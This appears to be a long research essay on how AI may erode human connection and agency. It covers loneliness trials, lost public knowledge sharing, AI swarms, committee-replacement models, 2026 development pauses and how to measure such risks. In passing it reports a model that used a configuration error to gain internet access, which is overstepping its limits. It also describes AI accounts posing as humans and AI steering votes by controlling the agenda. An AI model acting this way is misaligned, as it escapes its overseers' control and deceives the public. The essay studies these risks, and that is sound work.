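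The most direct test of whether chatbots make people lonelier is a French trial. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Those who talked to AI became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than the others. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family, although they enjoyed the conversations.

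These effects may be small. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, describes a planned sample large enough to detect a change of 0.06 standard deviations. That would move someone of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, which the person would hardly notice.

It is also unclear how much of the harm comes from AI itself. Fréget told Osmonbekov that the conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, leaving people less inclined to go out. If so, writing about one's troubles for a month might do the same, but the French trial had no diary-keeping group for comparison. Similarly, when Kirk and colleagues assigned topics at random, people who discussed personal matters with AI ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

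### Longer studies

Most studies that last longer than a month have observed people who chose whether to use a chatbot. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people used social chatbots more, they later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. More chatbot use did not predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

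*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a popular companion service, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept using it for companionship had less contact with people and lower well-being. The researchers adjusted their results statistically for the 63% who didn't take the second survey, but no adjustment can fully make up for the missing answers.

An Aalto University study compared the Reddit posts of people who used Replika, a companion app, with those of similar people who didn't. The university's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts among the users, and describes the work as one of the first long-term causal studies. But users told the same researchers that they had often turned to a companion after a bereavement or a breakup, and a comparison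 group can't easily account for such events if nobody posted about them.

### How relief and isolation can both be real

Suppose a man rates his loneliness at 6 out of 10 on an ordinary evening, and half an hour with a chatbot brings it down to 4. He comes to rely on the chatbot, and after some weeks he starts skipping one of his two weekly dinners with friends. They invite him less often, and by spring his loneliness on an ordinary evening is 7, which the chatbot brings down to 5.

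A person's loneliness could fall by two points during every conversation with an AI and still be higher in spring than it was in autumn. De Freitas and colleagues measured the change from before to after a conversation, while Fréget and colleagues measured the change over months, so their results don't contradict each other.

The man becomes lonelier only because he had dinners to skip. A housebound widow whose friends have died may get the relief without losing company. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Li's team thinks AI companions could help isolated people more than students. However, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI. A trial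 that randomly gave chatbots to isolated people and followed them for a year would do more to settle this than another month-long study of students or the general public.

### Questions people no longer ask one another

Much contact between people begins with a small need, as when a woman rang her brother about her noisy car. One request also makes the next easier. If a new father asks a neighbour about his baby's rash, the neighbour may feel free to ask to borrow his ladder next month.

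Nobody keeps a record of what neighbours ask each other, so researchers have studied websites. The clearest case is Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions for free and anyone can read the answers. People posted around 200,000 questions a month at the site's peak in the 2010s, but only a few thousand a month by the end of 2025.

The number of questions on Stack Overflow had been falling for years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Many common questions already had answers, and newcomers complained of harsh treatment by moderators. To isolate ChatGPT's effect, *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was bad at mathematics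 at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites.

That is good evidence that chatbots caused a large part of the early fall. It doesn't show how much of the later collapse they caused. Better chatbots are the obvious explanation, but a shrinking site also gives people less reason to visit.

*The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) also found a decline on Stack Overflow, especially on topics that ChatGPT handled well. But it found no decline in Reddit's communities for programmers, and suggests that stronger social bonds protected them. Stack Overflow discourages small talk and even asks users not to write "thanks". People went there for answers, and left when they could get answers elsewhere. On Reddit, programmers also joke, complain and give career advice.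 The difference is encouraging for communities that people join for each other's company, though the study covers only the first months of ChatGPT.

Stack Overflow's decline is therefore a better example of lost public knowledge than of lost friendship. An answer posted there could help anyone who later had the same problem, whereas a chatbot's answer stays in one person's private conversation. Acemoglu and colleagues describe this kind of loss in their model of knowledge collapse.

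Wikipedia has held up better. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported that human visits had fallen by about 8% in a year, and blamed AI summaries in search engines and younger people's preference for social video. The foundation worries that fewer readers will mean fewer volunteers, since most editors start as readers. But Wikipedia lost more than a third of its active English-language editors between 2007 and 2013, long before chatbots, partly because it had become less welcoming to beginners.

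Similar changes may be happening at work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 Procter & Gamble employees develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People who worked alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. This suggests that employees with AI may need one another less, but the experiment measured the quality of the ideas, so it doesn't show whether colleagues who use AI become less close.

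### Doubt about who is speaking

People can also lose touch with strangers if they stop believing that the strangers are real. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in Science in 2026) warns of swarms of AI agents that imitate human social life to manipulate it. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies this idea to Africa, defines a swarm more exactly as a group of agents that keep lasting identities, share information, adapt to how people respond, and pursue a common aim with some independence from the humans who set it.

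Suppose a town is debating a wind farm. Thirty AI-run accounts in its online group have spent a year chatting about football and potholes, and now they all oppose the turbines. An undecided resident concludes that most of her neighbours do too. Older bots that posted the same slogan thirty times would have fooled few people. If residents discover the deception, they may also start to suspect the real neighbours who opposed the wind farm all along.

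Some of the necessary abilities are well established. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI at once and then say which was human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, people chose it over the real human 73% of the time. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum for months, and the forum's moderators learned of them only when the researchers told them in 2025. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor.

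Neither case involved a swarm, because the accounts didn't coordinate with one another. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* concludes that memory, planning, consistent personas and communication between agents are already emerging, but that nobody has yet proved that autonomous swarms are in wide use. Schroeder and colleagues say that the impact of swarms "is not predetermined". They warn about what is becoming possible but don't measure any effect on society.

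Experiments show that suspicion of AI use can harm relations between people. *Artificial Intelligence in Communication Impacts Language and Social Relationships* (Hohenstein et al., 2023) describes experiments in which pairs of people chatted and some could use replies suggested by an AI. People who used the suggestions wrote more warmly, and their partners felt closer to them. But the more someone suspected a partner of using AI, the less they liked that partner, whether or not the suspicion was right.

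Surveys don't yet show such an effect on society as a whole. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who say most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, and was still 34% in 2023 and 2024. Chatbots can't have caused the fall, and trust didn't drop further in their first two years. But the question is about people in general. Someone may trust their neighbours as much as ever and still stop replying to strangers online, and this survey would not detect that.

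### AI that helps people agree

AI can also help people who disagree. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), published in Science, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It worked in four steps:

1. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age.
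2. The AI drafted several statements for the whole group and predicted how each member would rank them.
3. Members saw the statement with the best predicted rankings overall and wrote criticisms of it.
4. The AI revised the statement in response, and members voted.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the research. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements also gave weight to minority criticisms. The preference for AI was modest, but the models have improved greatly since, so these figures are an early indication of what such a system can do.

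For community, the main limitation is that participants wrote to a machine and not to each other. Two neighbours could both approve a statement about the voting age without learning each other's names. Ordinary town meetings produce worse statements, but people who attend them may learn that an opponent is decent, funny or worried about the same school. In an earlier experiment that kept this contact, Argyle and colleagues (2023) paired Americans who disagreed about gun control for an online chat and had an AI suggest more considerate ways to phrase their messages. The conversations improved and people showed more respect for the other side, but they didn't change their minds about guns.

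People may not want AI in this role. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,850 Germans about taking part in public discussions. Respondents were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be worse. Those who already liked AI were less put off, so AI-run discussions might attract a narrower set of citizens. But the respondents were judging a description, while Tessler's participants had used the system, so some of the reluctance might disappear with experience.

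### Declines that began before chatbots

Americans were already spending more time alone before ChatGPT was released. Kannan and Veazie (2022) found in national time-use diaries that time alone rose from 285 minutes a day in 2003 to 309 in 2019. The *World Happiness Report* for 2025 found that the share of Americans who ate every meal of the previous day alone rose by 53% between 2003 and 2023. Valeria Pfeifer, a psychologist whom Osmonbekov interviewed, found that people speak about 30% fewer words than two decades ago. She considers technology one of the main reasons, though for most of that period the technology was not chatbots. Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone* (2000) traced falling membership of American clubs and associations back to the 1960s and 1970s.

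The French trial suggests that AI can add to this trend, since people assigned to talk to AI ate more dinners alone. But AI can't explain the rise in solitary meals before 2022. The older decline may help explain why so many people like AI companions, which fits Folk and Dunn's finding that people turned to chatbots after they began to feel less connected. If so, we could learn little about whether chatbot use causes loneliness or the reverse from seeing both rise together.

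Sudden changes in who can use a product offer a better test. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Researchers could compare users just under 18 with those just over 18 to see whether the ones who lost access spent more time with friends, switched to another chatbot, or did something else alone.

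## Whether the losses add up to something irreversible

Most of the harm that researchers have measured so far is recoverable. A pupil who has relied on a chatbot can stop using it and practise fractions, and a man who has lost touch with his friends can ring them. The harm would become an existential catastrophe only if the separate losses combined to leave people unable to regain their influence. No experiment can test that directly, so the argument relies on formal models, history and how people reacted to AI in 2026.

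### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose measuring the loss with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of decision-makers whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. They would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

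Suppose a town's planning committee has five members, and any three can approve a plan. There are ten possible groups of three, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The town then replaces the members with AI systems one at a time.

| AI members | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
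| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, people can still approve a plan without AI support, but only if all three agree. After the third replacement, people can no longer do this, and the AI members can approve a plan that both remaining people oppose. Every row has ten minimal coalitions of three members, so an inspector who tracked only their number and size would see no change. Tracking their composition gives an early warning, because the first replacement eliminates six of the ten all-human coalitions while people still hold four of the five seats.

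When an AI replaces a person, the person loses a seat (disenfranchisement) and an AI gains one (AI enfranchisement). Moon and Boudreaux count both among the ways people lose agency, and either can happen alone. If the town kept all five people and added two AI members, nobody would lose a seat, but a majority would take four votes instead of three. People who wanted to act without AI support would then need four of the five human votes.

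In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. In the town, one group would settle housing, policing and the budget, and nobody else could settle anything without it. This isn't dangerous in itself, since a jury that must be unanimous also has just one minimal coalition, made up of all twelve jurors. The danger depends on who belongs to the group and how much it controls.

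Such a state would be hard to leave because the group would have to agree to give up its power. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux adds that people might no longer have the skills to take over from AI, and that removing it from many institutions at once would be costly. On the planning committee, two people can't outvote three AI members to bring back their old colleagues, but the town council could still reinstate them. The loss is therefore reversible as long as some higher body answers to people.

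Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as government, the military and critical infrastructure. If the committee with three AI members required at least one human vote for every approval, its two human members could block a plan if both refused to approve it. That veto could prevent further losses, but they still couldn't pass a plan or restore the human seats without AI support.

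### Votes that no longer decide anything

The remaining route is agenda control, in which AI casts no vote but shapes the options that people see. Suppose all five committee members are human again and are choosing a use for an empty site. An AI system reads forty proposals and shortlists a supermarket and a car park because they should pass legal review fastest. All ten minimal coalitions are still human. One of the proposals was for a library, which all five members would have preferred, but they never see it and vote unanimously for the supermarket.

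An agenda can decide a vote even if it hides nothing. Suppose the members know about all three remaining options and rank them as follows:

- Two members prefer a park to flats, and flats to a shop.
- Two prefer flats to a shop, and a shop to a park.
- One prefers a shop to a park, and a park to flats.

The park beats the flats by 3 votes to 2, the flats beat the shop by 4 to 1, and the shop beats the park by 3 to 2. If the committee first votes between the flats and the shop, the flats win and then lose to the park. If it starts with the shop and the park, the final winner is the flats, and if it starts with the park and the flats, the shop wins. An AI system that knew the members' preferences and chose the order of votes could therefore choose the winner.

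Human chairs have long been able to do this, and no voting rule avoids every such problem. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns procedures for combining individual rankings into a collective one (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). With three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all of Arrow's conditions. Brunner and Mihara (2000) describe how the decisive coalitions then form an "ultrafilter", so the members shared by any two of them are together decisive too. In a finite group, one can keep taking these overlaps until only one person is left. Majority voting avoids a dictator but allows the cycle in the example.

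AI could exploit such cycles more often than a human chair could, because it could predict preferences and arrange votes for thousands of committees. Counting seats wouldn't reveal this. A town could instead ask members to write down their own options before they see the AI's list, or give some committees the full list and check whether they decide differently. Boudreaux similarly sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything.

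### What the model assumes

Using these measures requires knowing who the decision-makers are and what rule they follow. That is easy for a court or a parliament but hard for a culture, since no identifiable group decides which stories people tell. Counting members can also mislead. Three copies of one AI model might in effect be a single decision-maker, and so might five people who all ask the same chatbot how to vote.

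The measures also don't show whether AI members decide well, or whether they act on behalf of the people they replaced. Moon and Boudreaux describe the end state but don't forecast that any society will reach it.

### Resistance and reversal

Jedlička thinks people would probably fight back before then, and he faults accounts of gradual disempowerment for leaving out resistance. He points out that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. Psychologists have also found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to restore it.

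Countries also differ. The European Union has strong traditions of regulation and social protection, China's Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss, which would require all these systems to reach the same outcome. Jedlička thinks they are more likely to diverge.

He calls one possibility a "social singularity". People might react so strongly to the prospect of superintelligence that they redirect or stop its development before it arrives. In that case, predictions of disempowerment could help prevent it.

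His historical examples support him less well. The Luddites broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, but the government sent in thousands of troops, made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed. A better example of reversal comes from 2020, when the pandemic stopped exams in England and a statistical formula set many pupils' A-level grades. Pupils protested, and within four days of the results the government dropped the formula and let pupils use their teachers' grades. It could act so quickly because teachers had already assessed every pupil. If schools had stopped asking teachers to do that, there would have been no teachers' grades to use, even if pupils had protested just as loudly.

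Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. He notes that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in charge, that those who earn a living from AI may defend it, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for years before unrest interrupts it. He doesn't specify when resistance would prevail. Kulveit and colleagues expect protest to become ineffective once governments rely on AI. Both could therefore be right if resistance can work early on but not later.

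### What happened in 2026

The year's events support part of Jedlička's critique. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. According to the letter's text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories didn't call for a pause.

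Governments and companies sometimes paused or slowed AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development in September. These steps came before any AI system had taken control of a country, so people were reacting partly to what they expected.

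However, the companies' own pauses were short. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed 11 days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. On November 30, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks only a law could make every company comply. OpenAI also released two new models in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

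These measures also did nothing to limit how many decisions people hand over to AI, because they concerned security, escaping agents and the speed of research. A company can postpone its next model while its customers rely more on the current one, and ChatGPT kept gaining users. The disempowerment hypothesis is about adoption, and the events of 2026 are weak evidence of resistance to that, although they are good evidence of resistance to rapid development.

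Competition may also leave countries more room to slow AI development than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. An American slowdown would therefore slow China too, and the United States could probably keep its lead. This is one analyst's estimate, and it depends on how the slowdown worked. A slowdown also wouldn't relieve the competitive pressure on manufacturers and armies to use the AI that already exists.

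### Whether well-aligned AI would warn people

If AI systems were honest and helpful, people wouldn't have to notice the danger on their own. A resident could ask an assistant whether the council still responded to public opinion, and get a truthful answer while there was still time to act. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this argument about a few powerful people, but it applies to everyone else too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that AI agents could detect manipulation and help people organise against companies or governments that overreach. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* imagines voters deciding hundreds of ballot questions with AI help, which would give them more control over policy than they have now.

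This is a serious objection to the idea that people would lose control without realising it, but realising it may not be enough to prevent it. The hammer manufacturer who replaces his workers knows what he is doing, and does it because his competitor has. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" understood AI better than almost anyone, and they warned that no company or country could easily slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same trap. Good AI could help rivals negotiate an agreement and check that everyone kept it, but they would still need institutions able to enforce it.

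It also matters whom the AI serves. The Carnegie Endowment warns that leaders with a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy could bypass the officials who might otherwise refuse their orders. Qureshi describes a similar risk inside companies, where AI workers loyal to a few people at the top could replace human staff. An AI system could warn those few people about a loss of human influence, but they might want that to happen.

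*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that AI can do what people intend and still reduce their control, because its solutions increasingly shape what they choose. The argument is theoretical, but consistent with the evidence that people learn less when a chatbot does their work. An assistant would warn people about this loss of control only if its designers had told it to value people's ability to decide for themselves.

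We also can't safely assume that AI will be well aligned. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Some people might accept the outcome even after hearing the warning. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an AI developer who expects humanity to live permanently under a benevolent AI. The developer doesn't want this, but considers it much better than extinction. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems.

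Amodei has said that people should turn some life-critical decisions over to AI, but he rejects the idea that it should govern. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he distinguishes governing from specific tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is less clear in a public office, where specific tasks such as assessing permits and drafting rules are part of governing.

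### Influence without wages

If AI made most human work nearly worthless, people would need some other source of economic power. In US businesses outside farming, the share of income that goes to workers has already fallen from about 63% in 2000 to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. The International Labour Organization put the worldwide share at 52.4% in 2024, down 1.6 percentage points in twenty years.

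Much of the fall in America's labour share came before chatbots, and economists also blame globalisation, earlier automation and the growing power of large companies. The labour share is also an imperfect measure of workers' influence. A few thousand dockworkers earn a tiny part of national income but can halt a country's trade by striking, as long as nobody can replace them.

Ownership is one possible substitute for wages, since people who owned shares in AI companies would profit from automation. But most people own little and would have to live off it. Suppose ordinary households own 30% of all capital and a rich minority owns the rest. Everyone earns 10% a year, but the households spend half their returns while the rich reinvest everything. After 30 years the households are more than four times as wealthy, but they have less influence because their share of all capital has fallen from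 30% to under 10%. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would make inequality grow in roughly this way unless governments cooperated to tax capital heavily.

Redistribution could correct that, as long as governments keep paying. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court later ruled that the dividend needs the legislature's approval like any other spending. People who had lost their political influence couldn't vote out politicians who cut their payments, as Alaskans still can.

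In 2000, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson published a model of why European elites gave poorer people the vote in the nineteenth century. Elites facing unrest could have offered money, but the poor had reason to doubt that the payments would continue after the unrest ended. The vote was a more credible promise because it gave people lasting power. This suggests that people should secure political rights, not just payments, while their work still gives them bargaining power. But the model doesn't show that elites would respect those rights if they no longer had anything to fear.

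Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025) that if AI displaced workers, governments could at first rely more on taxing what people buy. If AI systems later used a growing share of resources, governments might have to tax those systems directly. They would then depend on AI for revenue much as an oil state depends on oil.

The other option is to keep some jobs for people. Customers may always prefer a human singer, nurse or priest, and as machine-made goods became cheap, they could spend more of their income on such services. That could provide wages for many people, but it wouldn't necessarily preserve their influence. A waiter depends on diners' money, while a judge whose job the law reserves for humans can rule against the government. Preserving agency depends less on how many jobs people keep than on whether they keep the ones in which important decisions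 are made.

### Signs that recovery is getting harder

Boudreaux would track how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. A low override rate could mean that people have stopped checking the AI's recommendations, or only that the recommendations are usually right. Airports deal with a similar problem by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' monitors to see whether the screeners notice. An office could likewise insert a few wrong recommendations, record how many its staff spot, and correct the rest before they do any harm.

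| What to observe | People could still recover | Recovery is getting harder |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in AI recommendations | Staff catch most of them | Staff catch fewer each year |
| A planned week without AI | Work slows down | Essential work stops |
| Training | New staff learn to work unaided | The last people who can do so are retiring |
| Attempts to take a decision back from AI | Some succeed at a reasonable cost | They fail even with broad public support |
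| Elections | Policy changes when voters change their minds | Policy stays the same whoever wins |
| Public revenue | Many people and companies pay taxes | A few AI companies pay most of them |

Attempts to reverse a loss deserve the most attention because they directly test whether recovery is possible. In 2025 the payments company Klarna began hiring people for customer service again after its chief executive admitted that relying on AI had lowered quality. That shows a company can change course when AI does a job badly. A harder test would be a case in which AI did the job better and most people still wanted a human to do it.

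A bad result on one of these measures could have an innocent explanation. Policy may stay the same after an election because the winning parties agree, and a skill may disappear because nobody needs it. Innocent explanations would be much less plausible if most of the measures worsened together for several years, especially in courts, parliaments and armies. Even then, one country's loss need not be permanent if others kept the skills and could teach them again, as foreign engineers and doctors have helped countries rebuild after wars. The loss would become existential only if no country still had enough people, knowledge and power to reverse it.

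## How to analyse the risk before announcing it

It is easy to say that AI advice is eroding judgment, and hard to say what would show that it isn't. The sentence doesn't specify whose judgment, about what, or compared with when. An analyst who wants to find out whether it is true could work in this order:

1. Define the loss and who bears it, because evidence about one loss can't support a claim about another.
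2. Draw the causal path, because it shows what to measure and where someone could intervene.
3. Choose indicators and a baseline before collecting data, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the ones that moved.
4. Write down rival explanations and the result that would refute the claim, because almost any result can look like confirmation in hindsight.
5. Estimate the size of the loss and give a range, because a real effect may be too small to matter.
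6. Get outside review, including from critics and the people affected, because analysts rarely notice their own assumptions.
7. Draft the public claim last, because people find it hard to give up a result they have already announced.

### Defining the loss

Slattery and colleagues warn of jingle-jangle fallacies, psychologists' term for using one name for different things or different names for the same thing. Their example is "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. "Judgment" is also ambiguous. In *Who's in Charge?* it means value judgments, such as whether a partner behaved badly. In the Polish colonoscopy study it would mean spotting a polyp, and in the Turkish school trial it would mean choosing how to solve a problem. Someone who cites all three as proof that judgment is eroding has only one finding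 for each of three different abilities.

"Eroding" also needs care, because it implies that people are losing an ability they had. It doesn't cover pupils who never learn to solve equations or tenants who never knew which rent increases were lawful.

One testable version of the claim is that tenants who can tell whether a landlord's demand is lawful become worse at judging this on their own after a year of asking a chatbot. This version leaves out most of what made the original sentence alarming. The analyst would have to repeat the test with patients, voters and managers, and only similar results in several of these groups would support the general claim.

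### From a cause to a measurement

Slattery and colleagues sort risks by whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether anyone intends it, and whether it arises before or after the system's release. These questions are a useful start on tracing a causal path. In about a fifth of the risks the researchers coded, the cause was unclear or lay in how people and AI interact. The harm in the tenants' case also comes from an interaction, because the chatbot gives the advice and the tenant chooses to rely on it. Nobody intends the harm, and it happens after release, though the company may have made it more likely earlier by training the chatbot to give quick answers.

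The path has five steps. A tenant asks the chatbot, accepts the answer without working through the reasons, gets less practice, becomes worse at judging demands, and later accepts a bad demand they would once have caught. Figures on how many people use chatbots are evidence only for the first step. Override rates, which Boudreaux would track in institutions, bear on the second. A tenant may instead read the chatbot's explanation, learn the rule and improve. Both paths could occur in different people, so an average effect of zero might hide one group getting better and another getting worse.

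The main indicator, taken from the fourth link, is the share of demands that tenants judge correctly without AI. Suppose an analyst recruits 1,000 tenants, gives a random half a chatbot for a year, and persuades the rest to do without one. The scores below are invented.

| Group | At the start, alone | After a year, alone | After a year, with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 70% | 66% | 85% |
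| Comparison | 70% | 72% | not tested |

Without the chatbot, the chatbot group scores 4 points lower than it did at the start. Its loss is 6 points relative to the other group, because tenants normally improve a little with experience. With the chatbot, however, the same people score 15 points higher than they did at the start. The 6-point loss measures erosion, but a tenant deciding whether to use a chatbot would also want to know about the 15-point gain.

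### Rival explanations

A gap of 6 points could have causes other than lost judgment, and each of them predicts something the analyst can check.

| Rival explanation | What it predicts | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants still have the skill but stop trying when the chatbot disappears | The gap closes when correct answers earn money | Pay for accuracy |
| Weaker tenants dropped out of the comparison group | Those who left had low first scores | Compare the first scores of everyone who left |
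| Chatbot users missed a change in the law | The gap appears only in questions about the new rules | Score old and new rules separately |
| Chatbot users are merely rusty | The gap closes after a little practice | Test again a month later |

A study without random assignment would have a worse problem, because people who already doubt their own judgment may be more likely to turn to chatbots.

The analyst should also write down in advance which results would refute the claim, such as a gap of less than 2 points or one that disappears after a month without the chatbot. Someone else should keep a dated copy. Otherwise an analyst who finds no effect on rent increases may keep searching, find an effect on questions about deposits among tenants under 30, and announce that instead.

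### Estimating a rare harm

Chance alone leaves some uncertainty about the tenants' 6 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% range is about 4 to 8, which is precise enough to be useful. Severe but rare harms, such as a chatbot confirming somebody's delusion, are much harder to estimate, because a trial of 1,000 people might not include a single case. Researchers so use software to search huge numbers of conversations for such cases, but a detector that sounds accurate can give badly misleading results.

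Suppose 1 conversation in 1,300 is truly harmful. A hypothetical detector catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 1.3 million conversations:

- 1,000 are harmful and 1,299,000 are not.
- The detector correctly flags 90% of 1,000, which is 900.
- It wrongly flags 1% of 1,299,000, which is 12,990.
- It raises 13,890 flags in all, and 900 ÷ 13,890 is about 6.5%.

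So about 14 of every 15 flags are wrong. An analyst who only counted flags would announce that 1 conversation in 94 is harmful, which is 14 times the true rate. Most flags are wrong because harmless conversations are so common that the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers all the harmful ones, not because the detector is especially bad. If 1 conversation in 10 were harmful, 91% of the same detector's flags would be right.

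The figure of 1 in 1,300 comes from *Who's in Charge?*, in which an AI model rated that share of conversations as having severe potential to distort beliefs. It measures how often the model flagged conversations, and nobody knows how often true harm occurred. The model can't have been as error-prone as the hypothetical detector, which would have flagged about 13 times as many conversations.

People can correct much of the error by reading a random sample of the flagged conversations. In a sample of 500, they would expect to find about 32 harmful ones. From that they could estimate that 4% to 9% of all flags are correct, which is 600 to 1,200 conversations. That range is wide, but it is far closer to the truth than the raw count of 13,890 flags.

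Reading the flagged conversations doesn't reveal what the detector missed. The remaining 100 harmful conversations are scattered among nearly 1.3 million unflagged ones, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of them. It helps to sample more heavily from subjects where harm is more likely, such as health and relationships, and then weight the results by how common each subject is. Reviewers should see flagged and unflagged conversations mixed together without knowing which are which, because they might otherwise defer to the software.

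Small tests of a detector are also less reassuring than they look. If the detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless conversations, its false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, false alarms would outnumber harmful conversations.

Examining flagged conversations can reveal that the software is measuring the wrong thing. *Who's in Charge?* looked for users who treated Claude as an authority over them. The second most common pattern among the flagged conversations it examined was the reverse, with users making the AI play the servant and call them "Master".

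A published range may also leave out the largest source of error. *Who's in Charge?* estimates that people adopted and acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, with a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. An interval of this kind covers only random sampling error. It doesn't cover mistakes in the ratings or the relevant conversations that the first filter discarded, which were about a tenth of those it should have kept, so the estimate is much less certain than the interval suggests.

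### What a survey of experts can add

Researchers cannot run a trial to test whether a society will lose its influence over its government, so they also ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their minds. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

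The team invited people from a database it had compiled from conference attendees, publication authors and professional referrals. It also recruited through participants' nominations, professional networks and a self-nomination form. Members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research. Of the 826 people invited through the database or by nomination, 163 took part.

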